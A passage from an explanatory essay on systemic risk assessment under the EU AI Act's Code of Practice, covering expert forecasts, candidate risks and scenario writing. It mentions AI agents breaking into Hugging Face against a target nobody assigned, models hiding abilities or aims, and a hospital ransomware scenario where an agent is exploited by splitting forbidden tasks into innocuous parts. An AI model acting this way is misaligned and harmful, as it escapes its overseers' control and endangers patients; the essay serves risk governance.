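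The best estimate sometimes lies outside the range of the experts' estimates. The essay considers two experts who each gather separate evidence and arrive at 25%. If both started from 50%, their combined evidence implies 10%. If both started from 10%, it implies 50%. A provider should therefore ask each expert for a starting estimate and what changed it. When several experts have each found a different reason to worry, their combined evidence implies a higher risk than any average of their estimates suggests.

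For a severe risk, the arithmetic mean is probably the best default, reported alongside the other results and all five estimates. A spread from 0.1% to 10% is also informative because it can reveal different assumptions. If the low estimates assume that operators can restart the grid by hand and the high one assumes that attackers will hit several countries at once, the provider has two scenarios to model separately.

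### What forecasters got wrong about biology

Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) applied elicitation to one of the Code's specified risks. FRI recruited 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated it again on the assumption that AI had reached one of 13 levels of capability, and for some of these on the further assumption that safeguards were in place. The median expert's answers included:

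- 0.3% with no assumption about AI
- 1.5% if a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments
- 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus
- 0.4% in that same case if AI companies prevented users from getting round their models' safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders

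These figures are useful for comparing options. In the influenza case, the safeguards removed about nine tenths of the increase in risk. The panel's dates proved far less reliable. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but FRI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. A provider that relied on the panel's dates would have expected a fivefold increase in risk in the next decade, when the condition for it had already been met.

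The provider should also not enter the whole increase into a risk model as the effect of troubleshooting skill. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) distinguishes how likely B is if A happens from how much A causes B. If a model beats virologists on a test, models have probably also become better at planning and searching, and the experts' 1.5% may reflect all of these improvements.

People may also overstate, when asked hypothetically, how much a piece of news would change their minds. For a later FRI study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists some months after o3 had met the condition. The participants' median probability of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%. This could also be because the mix of participants was different,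 or because some of them may not have known about the virology result.

The main purpose of that survey was to predict the results of a randomised trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use AI models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group to complete all three core tasks. In the trial, 6.6% of the internet-only group (roughly five people) and 5.2% of the AI group (roughly four) completed them.

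Forecasters had expected models to pass a difficult virology test much later than they did, and to help novices in a real laboratory much more than they did. Virologists made the least accurate predictions of the laboratory trial, with medians of 30% and 40%, while superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%. The groups were small, so this ranking is uncertain, but it supports putting a few generalist forecasters on a technical panel. The trial had too few successes to rule out a modest benefit from AI, and it does not show what the much stronger models of late 2026 could do.

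The forecasters did respond to the evidence. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%, and the estimates moved closer together. The forecasters also said how they would respond if a later trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. In that case, the median would rise to 0.7%. A provider can use such answers to judge how informative a test would be before paying for it.

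METR, which evaluates AI models, used conditional questions in a similar way in a pilot study on whether AI will speed up AI research (METR, 2025). Experts and superforecasters put the chance of a threefold acceleration at about 20% if AI outperformed human researchers on month-long open-ended projects. They agreed that they would learn little from AI beating humans on day-long tasks, since many of them already expected it by 2027. A provider assessing loss of control could use a panel like this to decide which evaluations to build.

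### How AI forecasts have scored

Forecasters have underestimated AI's abilities for several years. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so, and domain experts gave it 8.6%. The same people were too optimistic about green hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they did not underestimate technology in general.

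Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts of AI progress with what happened over the next 18 months. The review included Todd's own forecasts for LEAP, which were more bullish than most. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

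| What people forecast | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
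| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. Alexander notes that even in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem within the year.

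More recent forecasts have gone out of date just as quickly. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a LEAP survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. The median expert expected AI to manage 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of the year. METR published a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

A few forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described an unusually rapid path to superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the scenario's measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. Todd also points out that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

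Todd attributes much of the error to one uncertainty, whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so the many misses are not independent evidence. Todd's early forecasts often fell between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. Todd had corrected this by the end of 2025 and did better afterwards, so a provider should not assume that every future panel will underestimate progress by the same amount.

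### Using a forecast that is probably too slow

The record justifies moving capability dates earlier but not raising every estimate of harm, because the Active Site trial shows that a capable model may help real people less than experts expect. If a panel's median date for a dangerous capability is 2029, with a 10% chance that it arrives by the end of 2027, the provider should have the evaluation and safeguards ready for 2027. It can keep its estimate of how often attackers succeed unchanged until it has evidence about attackers.

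A provider can make this correction under two other parts of the Code, in Zacherl's copy. Measure 1.1 requires the Framework to estimate when the provider will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far. The estimate can be a range or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys and forecasts made with other providers. Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin that takes into account the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A provider that gives a single expected date, with no allowance for earlier arrival, ignores the record of the past two years. Such an allowance also fits the recital on precaution, which refers to where research trends are heading.

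For the general trends that Measure 3.1 mentions, such as computing power and algorithmic efficiency, a simple trend line is a sensible baseline. In the 2022 tournament, neither individual forecasters nor pooled forecasts did better than a formula that extended the current trend. Experts are more useful for explaining why the trend might change, for instance because of an electricity shortage.

AI systems can now produce forecasts cheaply. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found no statistically significant difference between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI forecasters. However, risk assessment depends on conditional questions and questions about AI progress, the two kinds where Alexander sees the most doubt. The AI forecasters of a year earlier did markedly worse on conditional questions. A provider could use AI forecasters to update a panel's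 forecasts every week and reconvene the panel when the forecasts move sharply.

### What affected people know

The last method in Measure 3.1 covers lay interviews, surveys, community consultations and other participatory research, including on how models affect vulnerable groups. These methods are better suited to asking people about their own lives than about the timing of AI progress. In the May 2026 LEAP survey, the public's median date for AI completing eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability was 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters.

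Affected people know things that a virologist or a security engineer has no particular insight into, such as how they use a model day to day, what they have stopped doing since they began using it, and whom they would tell if something went wrong. Suppose a provider interviews carers of people with dementia and learns that some patients ask a chatbot about every phone call they receive. Anyone who can influence the chatbot's answers could try to defraud all of those patients at once, a risk the provider's staff had not considered. The provider can then write a scenario about this fraud and test whether the model resists the manipulation.

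The method is best suited to harmful manipulation and risks to fundamental rights. It can also improve severity estimates for cyber offence, since nurses, for example, know how long a ward can run on paper records after a cyberattack. Office workers who supervise AI agents can help a provider assess loss of control by saying whether they actually read what they approve. The method provides little information about how someone might make a biological weapon, though communities that have lived through an epidemic could explain why people ignore health warnings.

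Opinion polls are a weaker form of this evidence. In the LEAP survey, 58.3% of experts expected AI to make people in the United States better at difficult decisions over the next 20 years, compared with 36.9% of the public. Two thirds of each group expected people to become worse at forming meaningful relationships. These answers can help a provider choose topics to investigate, but they are predictions about society, not reports of what has happened to people. A provider learns more by asking people about particular events, such as the last time they followed a chatbot's advice over a friend's.

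Self-reports can miss manipulation, because people cannot describe influence they did not notice. Providers can fill part of this gap by interviewing relatives and by asking the same people about their habits and opinions several months apart. A survey of current users also leaves out people who quit after a bad experience and people who never used the model but received a scam written with it. Charities, unions and patient groups can reach some of these people, and paying participants will bring in those who are less eager to take part.

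Measure 3.5 gives "frequent dialogues with affected stakeholders" as a related example for the period after release, so a provider can keep the same groups involved. Public documents are a poor guide to how many signatories do any of this, because the full Model Reports go to the AI Office and signatories publish only summaries, and only where necessary. A summary may also omit consultations that took place.

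## Listing candidate risks and deciding which are systemic

Once a provider has gathered evidence, it has to decide which risks the rest of the assessment will cover. Under Measure 2.1, the provider looks for candidate risks, analyses them and keeps those that are systemic. It also includes the four specified risks, whatever the analysis shows.

The open route has three steps:

1. Compile a list of risks that could stem from the model and be systemic. The starting point is five broad types in Appendix 1.1: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.
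2. Analyse the nature of each candidate (Appendix 1.2) and its sources (Appendix 1.3).
3. Decide from that analysis which candidates are systemic.

According to Zacherl's copy, in the first step the provider must consider not only its own research but also relevant information from the AI Office, the Scientific Panel of Independent Experts, and other initiatives that the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose. Appendix 1.1 adds examples that signatories "will draw upon", such as major accidents, public mental health, discrimination, privacy, the environment, democratic processes and concentration of power. A provider must consider these examples but may decide that none of them is systemic for its model.

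The Act uses "systemic" in a different sense from some other sources. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it for risks that arise from widespread deployment across society, and classifies deliberate attacks separately as misuse. Under the Act, a single group's attack with a biological weapon can be a systemic risk if a frontier model made it possible.

### The four specified risks

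Appendix 1.4 defines the four risks on the fixed route:

- CBRN: the model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents. This includes significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors, or significantly increasing the harm they could do, at any stage from designing a weapon to using it.
- Loss of control: people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include deception, self-replication, power-seeking, and a model that creates or improves other AI systems by itself.
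- Cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure. It could do this by finding vulnerabilities, writing programs that exploit them, or running many attacks at once.
- Harmful manipulation: the model enables the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The targets are large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

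A provider has to analyse every risk on this list, even if the conclusion seems obvious. Including a risk on the list does not mean that the model is dangerous. After analysing the CBRN risk, for example, a provider may find that its model gives almost no help with weapons and conclude that the risk is acceptable.

Some of the definitions are narrower than their names suggest. Cyber offence covers large-scale and sophisticated attacks, so a wave of crude phishing emails may fall outside it. Manipulation has to be strategic, which probably excludes a chatbot that misleads people by mistake. CBRN is broader than it sounds because it includes accidents. If a case falls just outside a definition, the provider should put it through the open route.

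### Finding candidates with the source lists

Appendix 1.3 lists 37 possible sources of systemic risk: 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 affordances and other factors. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said they had never seen such good taxonomies of dangerous capabilities, propensities and affordances. The lists are most useful as prompts. Staff can combine each source with each of the five risk types, which gives 185 pairs, and ask what could result from each pair.

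| Source | Risk type | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory bias (propensity) | Fundamental rights | Thousands of employers screen applicants with one model, which turns down the same people everywhere |
| Collusion with other AI systems (propensity) | Society as a whole | Rival retailers' pricing agents settle on higher prices without any instruction to do so |
| Control of physical systems (capability) | Safety | After one faulty update, robots in hundreds of warehouses stop avoiding people |
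| Number of end-users (contextual factor) | Public health | Millions of patients receive the same wrong advice about a drug within a week |

Many pairs will produce no risk, and others will duplicate one already listed. Some sources are too general to suggest a harm by themselves. A lack of explainability, for instance, mainly makes other failures harder to notice, so staff should also try combinations of sources. Bias in a model that one small firm uses is a local problem, but the same bias in a model with many business users could be systemic.

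The lists in Appendix 1.3 are explicitly non-exhaustive, so it helps to compare the provider's list of candidate risks with one from another source. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) sorts frontier risks into five areas: misuse and crime, information integrity, critical systems, social cognition and structure, and catastrophic and existential risks. It includes slow effects on education, which the Code's examples do not mention. A provider whose list omits education should be able to explain why.

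### The filter

Appendix 1.2 separates essential characteristics from contributing ones. The essential ones are the three conditions in the Act's definition: the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the Union market, and can spread at scale across the value chain.

In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh argue for a broad reading of the condition about the market, because the Act's definition refers to an impact on the market due to negative effects on fundamental rights. The condition looks like a purely economic test, which would exclude many harms to rights, but they add that some of these harms pass even a narrow economic test. For instance, the labour market works less well if biased software keeps good applicants out of jobs. This condition is therefore unlikely to decide whether most serious candidate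 risks are systemic.

The six contributing characteristics inform the judgement:

- Capability-dependent: the risk grows as models become more capable, or first appears at the frontier.
- Reach-dependent: it grows with the model's reach.
- High velocity: it can materialise faster than anyone can respond.
- Compounding or cascading: it can set off other systemic risks or chain reactions.
- Hard to reverse: the damage is permanent or takes extraordinary effort to repair.
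- Asymmetric: a few people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

The Code has no rule for scoring the six contributing characteristics. On a natural reading, a candidate must have all three essential characteristics to be systemic, however many contributing ones it has, and one or two contributing ones can be enough. The contributing characteristics matter most in doubtful cases. For example, a provider unsure whether a harm's impact is significant has good reason to keep it on the list if the harm can't be undone.

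### What "specific to high-impact capabilities" means

Hacker and colleagues distinguish three readings of this phrase, which can be called the category, level and presence readings.

The category reading requires the whole kind of risk to be new with the most advanced models. Very few risks would qualify, since older models can already give some help with cyberattacks and disinformation. This reading would arguably exclude some of the Code's own specified risks, which is a strong argument against it.

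On the level reading, the kind of risk can be old, but the most advanced models must make it significantly larger. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Suppose a harm has a 2% chance of happening each year with older models and would affect 10,000 people, so the expected number affected is 200. If a frontier model raises the chance to 10% and the number to 50,000, the expected number is 5,000, or 25 times as many, and the risk is specific. If it only raises the chance to 2.2%, the expected number is 220 and the risk is not specific. The Act sets no minimum size for the increase.

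On the presence reading, a risk passes if the most advanced models have the capability behind it, even if many weaker models have it too. Generating text or images would count as such a capability, so almost any large-scale harm from a frontier model could pass.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open definition but conclude that the level reading prevails. That reading fits the Act's definition of risk and Recital 110, which describes systemic risks as increasing with capabilities. The presence reading fits badly with Article 51, which ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and computing power.

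Official statements also favour a strict approach but do not choose between the category and level readings. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call systemic risks "specific to the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The chapter's chairs and vice-chairs called this specificity the core of the definition. They also urged the Commission to state clearly that the duties cover only risks specific to the frontier, which suggests they did not consider the point settled.

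The European Commission's earlier set of answers, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, is looser. In it, the Commission accepts that some models below the frontier may pose systemic risks through their reach, scalability or surrounding software. This reflects its power to designate a model as posing systemic risk because the model's impact matches that of the most advanced ones. It is unclear how that power fits with a definition tied to frontier capabilities.

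The level reading is the best working assumption, but under it a risk can stop being specific when freely available models catch up with the frontier, even if the harm stays the same or grows. A provider should therefore hesitate to remove a risk from its list only because it is no longer specific, especially if the provider's own earlier releases helped to spread the capability.

### Three candidates

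The three candidates below plausibly meet the conditions about market impact and spread, at least for a widely used model, so the decision in each case depends on specificity.

| Candidate | Risk type | How it spreads across the value chain | Main contributing characteristics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-consensual intimate images | Fundamental rights | Image apps and social networks build on the model | High velocity, hard to reverse, asymmetric |
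| Emotional dependence on chatbots | Public health | Companion apps build on the model | Reach-dependent, possibly hard to reverse |
| Concentration of power | Society as a whole | Firms and public bodies come to rely on the model | Capability-dependent, compounding, hard to reverse, asymmetric |

Non-consensual intimate images are sexual pictures of real people made or shared without their agreement. Appendix 1.1 names them, so a signatory has to consider them. Hacker and colleagues point out that image models well behind the frontier already produce them. The category reading therefore excludes this risk, but the presence reading includes it.

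Under the level reading, the provider has to compare its model with older tools. Evaluators could use photographs of consenting adults and record how many pictures, how much skill and how many attempts each tool requires for a convincing result. If the older tool requires dozens of pictures and some technical knowledge, while the new model makes a realistic video from one photograph and one sentence, many more people could commit this abuse, which would be a good reason to treat the risk as systemic. Roughly equal results would not support treating it as systemic.

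Assessors could still disagree about why the harm grew as Grok produced such images at scale on the social network X. One might attribute the scale to X's large audience, which is unrelated to frontier capabilities, and another to Grok's ability to edit any photograph on a plain request. Both factors probably contributed, and a provider whose model can edit pictures of real people for a mass audience should keep the risk on its list.

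Under the Commission's guidelines, image and video generators can be general-purpose models. However, the Safety and Security Chapter places no obligations on the provider of a generator outside the systemic risk class, even if abusers prefer that generator to every frontier model.

Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot for comfort or company so heavily that it damages a person's health or relationships. The case that this risk is specific to frontier capabilities is weaker, because people also grow attached to fairly simple chatbots, and much of the increase in harm may come from the number of users. For chatbot conversations about self-harm, for example, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that harm per conversation fell while total harm rose. Reach can make a risk's impact significant, but on a strict reading it cannot make the risk specific to frontier capabilities.

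The counterargument is that newer models remember past conversations, speak in natural voices and respond more sensitively to mood, which could deepen attachment. A provider could test this by giving volunteers either its newest model or an older one for two months, then comparing their hours of use, contact with friends and distress when access ends. If the two groups don't differ, excluding the risk is reasonable. Until somebody runs such a test, the recital on precaution supports keeping the risk on the list.

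Concentration of power covers at least two risks. One is that much of the economy comes to depend on a few AI providers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which compares national rules, counts market concentration as a systemic risk only if the risk could impair all or part of a sector, with serious consequences for the real economy, and arises from the AI systems themselves rather than from market structure at large. Long contracts and the cost of data centres could also create dependence on a mediocre model, so assessors will differ on how much of this risk is specific to frontier capabilities.

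The other risk is that a small group uses AI to seize or entrench political power. Anyone attempting this today needs the cooperation of many officials, analysts and security staff, who may refuse. Only a model capable enough to do their work reliably removes that obstacle, so this risk passes even the category reading. People are more likely to disagree about how probable it is. The provider also has a conflict of interest, because the small group could include its own managers, so people outside the company should review any decision to exclude this risk.

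### The dispute over fundamental rights

None of the four specified risks is specifically a risk to fundamental rights, although the definition of harmful manipulation mentions those rights. Providers consider discrimination, privacy violations and intimate images only through the open route, where they can decide that these risks are not systemic.

Critics first objected to the third draft of the Code, which made assessing these risks optional. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) noted that the Act's definition of systemic risk names fundamental rights and that Recital 110 mentions bias, discrimination and privacy. In 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a group of organisations and academics warned that providers would choose which risks to assess instead of investigating what their models could do.

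ALLAI, which took part in the consultations, concludes in its assessment *GPAI Code of Practice* that the final Code no longer treats risks to fundamental rights as secondary. Hacker and colleagues still see a significant gap, because they expect providers and the AI Office to concentrate on the four specified risks. Both have a point. Once a provider has identified discrimination as systemic, it must write scenarios for it and analyse it, just as it must for cyber offence. But the provider can decide that discrimination is not systemic, which it cannot do for cyber offence.

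Defenders of the Code rely first on the Act's definition, which limits systemic risks to those specific to frontier capabilities. The European Commission stresses in its answers on the final Code that the Code cannot extend the Act's obligations, so the drafters had no power to make providers assess risks outside that definition. Bias and factual errors are hard cases because it is unclear whether they are specific to frontier capabilities. Hacker and colleagues cite error rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for the more advanced GPT-4, so on that measure the risk falls as models improve. They suggest that false answers from better models may still do more harm because they are more convincing. On bias, they find the evidence mixed but conclude that large-scale discrimination does qualify as a systemic risk, partly because companies use the best models so widely.

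In the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), sent to the Commission's executive vice-president, lawmakers who had worked on the Act rejected the narrow approach. They argued that once a model is in the class, its risks need not be narrowed further by severity or significance, and drew an analogy with the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The analogy does not help much with specificity because, as Hacker and colleagues note, the DSA does not limit systemic risk to the most advanced platforms. The AI Act does limit it to the most advanced models, and a letter written after the Act's adoption cannot remove that limit.

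The defenders also argue that other EU rules already deal with these harms. The DSA requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess risks to fundamental rights. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, a model built into such a service is presumed to meet the Act's corresponding duties unless significant risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems cover uses such as recruitment. On this view, the company that deploys a model knows its users and is better placed to protect them.

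But these laws leave gaps. Many ordinary chatbots are not high-risk systems, and the DSA does not cover a model that no very large platform has adopted. 5Rights Foundation and its co-signatories also argue that a model provider has a duty regardless of what duties others have. This argument is persuasive for bias that arises in training, since an employer who buys recruitment software can do little about such bias.

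The Act does require a link to frontier capabilities, as the defenders say, but on the level reading this only means that a provider has to ask whether its model makes a given harm significantly worse. That does not justify excluding fundamental rights as a class. The AI Office could narrow the dispute without amending the Code by publishing its view of when discrimination or intimate images are systemic risks, because Measure 2.1 would then oblige signatories to take that view into account.

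### How identification goes wrong

A provider can easily make the mistake of considering only the four specified risks. A final list with only those four can still be legitimate if the provider can show which other candidates it considered and why each one did not qualify as systemic.

Reasons for excluding a risk are often missing or too brief to check, such as "not applicable." A useful entry gives the condition that was not met and the change that would reopen the question. For intimate images, it might read: "We excluded this risk because the model cannot create or edit images. We will reconsider if we add image output."

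Some reasons for dropping a risk are clear enough but belong to a later stage. For example, filters that block the relevant requests do not show that a risk is absent, because the assessment generally covers unfiltered versions of the model too. Filters matter later, when the provider decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Merging distinct risks is harder to spot, because the list still looks complete. If a provider files emotional dependence under harmful manipulation, it will test whether the model can change people's opinions but not whether lonely users stop seeing their friends. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows the same problem with two specified risks, cyber offence and loss of control. A provider that files the break-in only under cyber offence will study how well the agents can hack, but may overlook the loss-of-control question of why they attacked a target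 that nobody had given them.

A provider that splits a risk too finely could miss that it is systemic. For example, it could list fraud against pensioners, students and small businesses separately, and find that none has a significant impact on the Union market on its own. The provider should group two candidates if the same capability causes them and the same safeguards would stop them, and keep them separate otherwise.

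## Writing systemic risk scenarios

Measure 2.2 requires the provider to write scenarios for every risk on the final list. Its only instruction, given in one sentence, is that the scenarios be "appropriate", including in their number and level of detail. The glossary defines a scenario only as one in which a systemic risk stemming from a model might materialise, so the Code does not specify what a scenario should contain.

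"Appropriate" means suitable and necessary for the purpose, so the best guide to writing an appropriate scenario is what the Code uses scenarios for. In Zacherl's copy of the Code, they have three main uses.

Risk modelling builds on systemic risk scenarios (Measure 3.3). A modeller traces a path from the AI model to the harm, so a scenario needs to set out the steps along that path and show where a defence might stop them.

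Second, testers must at least match the "model elicitation capabilities" of the misuse actors in the scenario (Appendix 3.2). Eliciting a model's best performance, for example by giving it better tools or training it further, is a different skill from hacking. Two machine-learning graduates with no criminal record may be much better at it than a gang of excellent hackers. The scenario therefore has to describe the attackers' skill with AI as well as their skill at the crime.

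Third, a provider can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed for the same risk (Appendix 2.2). This exempts the provider from independent external testing for that risk, among other duties. One condition is that the provider does not reasonably foresee any materially different scenario for the new model.

A provider can meet that condition more easily by writing vague scenarios. If its list already includes "hackers use AI to attack companies", almost nothing that a new model makes possible will count as materially different. The other conditions in Appendix 2.2 limit the problem, because the new model must also score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. They help less when a model has the same capabilities but is used in a new setting, such as when it is connected to hospital equipment. The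 list of differences that the provider must check omits affordances, which are covered only by a catch-all about "other reasonable grounds". A sensible reading is that a scenario is materially different if it requires a test or safeguard that the old ones did not.

### What a scenario has to state

These uses, together with the duties to estimate severity and to monitor the model after release, imply ten elements.

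| Element | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Actor, or the model that fails | Testers do not know whose skill to match |
| Intent | Staff plan the same safeguards for crimes and honest mistakes |
| Capability | Nobody can choose the right evaluation |
| Propensity | Staff test what the model can do but not what it tends to do |
| Affordance | Testers give the model the wrong tools or too little access |
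| Sequence of steps | Modellers have no path to model |
| Existing defences | The attack looks unstoppable |
| Victims | Nobody knows who would suffer most, or whom to interview |
| Scale of harm | One locked computer counts the same as a national outage |
| Signs that it is under way | Staff who monitor the released model do not know what to look for |

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) gives a shorter list based on practice in other high-risk industries. A well-formed scenario includes the initial hazard, the conditions that must hold beforehand, the events in causal order, the barriers that may succeed or fail, and the final harm. The list does not include warning signs, but a signatory still needs them because its Model Report must include the foreseeable conditions under which its case for acceptable risk would no longer hold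 (Measure 7.2).

Serious incident reports are also a useful template, because they must cover the harm, the chain of events, the victims and any safeguards that failed (Measure 9.2). A provider that writes its scenarios in the same form can later compare them with a real incident and see which step it got wrong.

### METR's sample scenarios

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is an obvious place to look for examples. METR wrote it as the Framework of an imaginary developer, with blanks to fill in, and put it in the public domain. The August 2025 version has 17 scenarios, each one to three sentences long:

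- four on cyber offence
- two on chemical and biological weapons
- eleven on loss of control, of which six involve AI that automates AI research and five involve a model that hides its abilities or aims
- none on harmful manipulation

In the ransomware scenario, an AI system helps criminals choose targets, break in and evade the police. It coordinates attacks on several valuable victims at once, so that the disruption spreads through supply chains. The scenario gives a modeller some steps, some victims and a type of harm, but it leaves out who the criminals are, how they got the model, what defences they face and how anyone would notice.

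METR leaves the damage figure blank, as "$X billion". In an earlier version, based on the Code's third draft, it put the damage at more than $10 billion. The placeholder is less informative, but it forces a company to choose its own figure.

METR offers the scenarios only as examples. In the November 2025 version, METR added that it did not believe the document was state of the art or reduced risks to acceptable levels. A signatory that copied the August list unchanged would not meet Measure 2.2, because it would have no scenario for one of the four specified risks.

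### A full scenario: ransomware against hospitals

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. A fuller version of such a scenario, for an AI agent and European hospitals, could read as follows:

> A group of about ten experienced criminals has run extortion schemes before, and has several months and up to €1 million to spend on a new one. Two members are good at getting AI models to do things that their developers forbid. The group rents an advanced AI agent through accounts in other people's names and runs hundreds of copies at once, all with internet access. The agent can find weaknesses in hospital networks and carry an intrusion through many stages with little guidance. It tends to keep working when someone splits a forbidden task into parts that each look like ordinary security work. The agents enter the networks of hospitals and of suppliers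 that serve many hospitals, extend their access, copy patient records and lock the systems that staff use for records, test results and appointments. The group demands payment and threatens to publish the records of any hospital that refuses. The attack could be stopped if the model refuses, the provider notices and closes the accounts, or a hospital detects the intruders early. A hospital could also limit the harm by restoring its systems from backups that the intruders cannot reach, or by sending urgent patients to neighbouring hospitals, unless the attack has reached them too. Within 30 days, at least 20 hospitals in three or more EU countries lose their main systems for a week or longer. They cancel operations and turn ambulances away. Some patients die who would have lived with prompt treatment, and others find their medical records online. The earliest signs are clusters of accounts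 that share payment details and whose requests add up to an intrusion. Later, hospitals in different countries report nearly identical attacks within days of each other.

The group's size, budget and preparation time come from the Code's glossary, which describes "non-state external threats" as roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and up to €1 million. The Code uses this profile for protecting models from theft, but it is also a convenient standard for a capable criminal group. The profile does not cover skill with AI models, so the scenario adds that.

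Another provider might reasonably set the threshold at 10 or 50 hospitals instead of 20, but a specific number lets an outsider check whether an event is "large-scale". The scenario doesn't include probabilities because they are estimated during the modelling.

The scenario counts deaths as well as money. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) measures harm only in US dollars, for simplicity, but notes that attacks on critical infrastructure can kill. Measuring only money would be misleading for hospitals, because an attack on a cosmetic surgery clinic might lose more revenue than an attack on an emergency ward.

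The scenario "Criminals misuse the model to attack the healthcare sector, with serious consequences" is too vague to test. It covers both a single phishing email to a dentist and a shutdown of every hospital in Belgium. Testers cannot tell what the model would have to do, so the provider could present almost any result as reassuring.

A scenario can also be too specific, and this mistake is harder to spot because the text looks thorough, as in this example: "On a Sunday night in February, four people use the agent to enter three children's hospitals in Lyon through a known flaw in one brand of appointment software, and demand €2 million from each." Testers could reproduce this exactly, but once the software company fixes the flaw, the scenario becomes impossible while the risk to hospitals is almost unchanged. The full version avoids this by not specifying how the attackers get in.

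### Choosing a set

One scenario cannot represent a whole risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes how SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, chose its cyber offence scenarios. SaferAI combined attackers, targets and types of attack, using mostly existing classifications, and got 560 combinations, far too many to model.

The researchers cut the set to nine scenarios with advice from four cybersecurity experts, using rules listed in the companion study by Murray and colleagues. They favoured kinds of attack that have been common and dropped unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. They also dropped near-duplicates and attacks in which they expected AI to make a negligible difference. In two pairs of scenarios, only the size of the victim differs, to show whether AI lets the same attackers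 take on better-defended targets.

The rule about common attacks could exclude new threats from AI, so Murray and colleagues also looked for attacks that were impossible before but may now be feasible. The rule about negligible difference is riskier for a provider than for a researcher, because it requires guessing what the assessment is meant to find out.

SaferAI's set does not vary how attackers get access to the model. The researchers assume that attackers have full use of its dangerous capabilities, which is reasonable for estimating the total risk from AI. A provider should vary the access route, since this is the part of the path over which it has most control. A set for cyber offence might start like this:

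| Who sets it off | Access to the model | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal group of ten | Rented accounts, with safeguards evaded | Hospitals lose their systems |
| A lone beginner | A free app built on the model | Thousands of small firms lose money |
| A state intelligence service | A stolen copy with the safeguards removed | A region loses electricity |
| A company's security staff, who mean no harm | Ordinary paid access | An agent checking the company's network shuts down a supplier that many firms share |
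| The model itself | The provider's own tests | Agents break into other companies |

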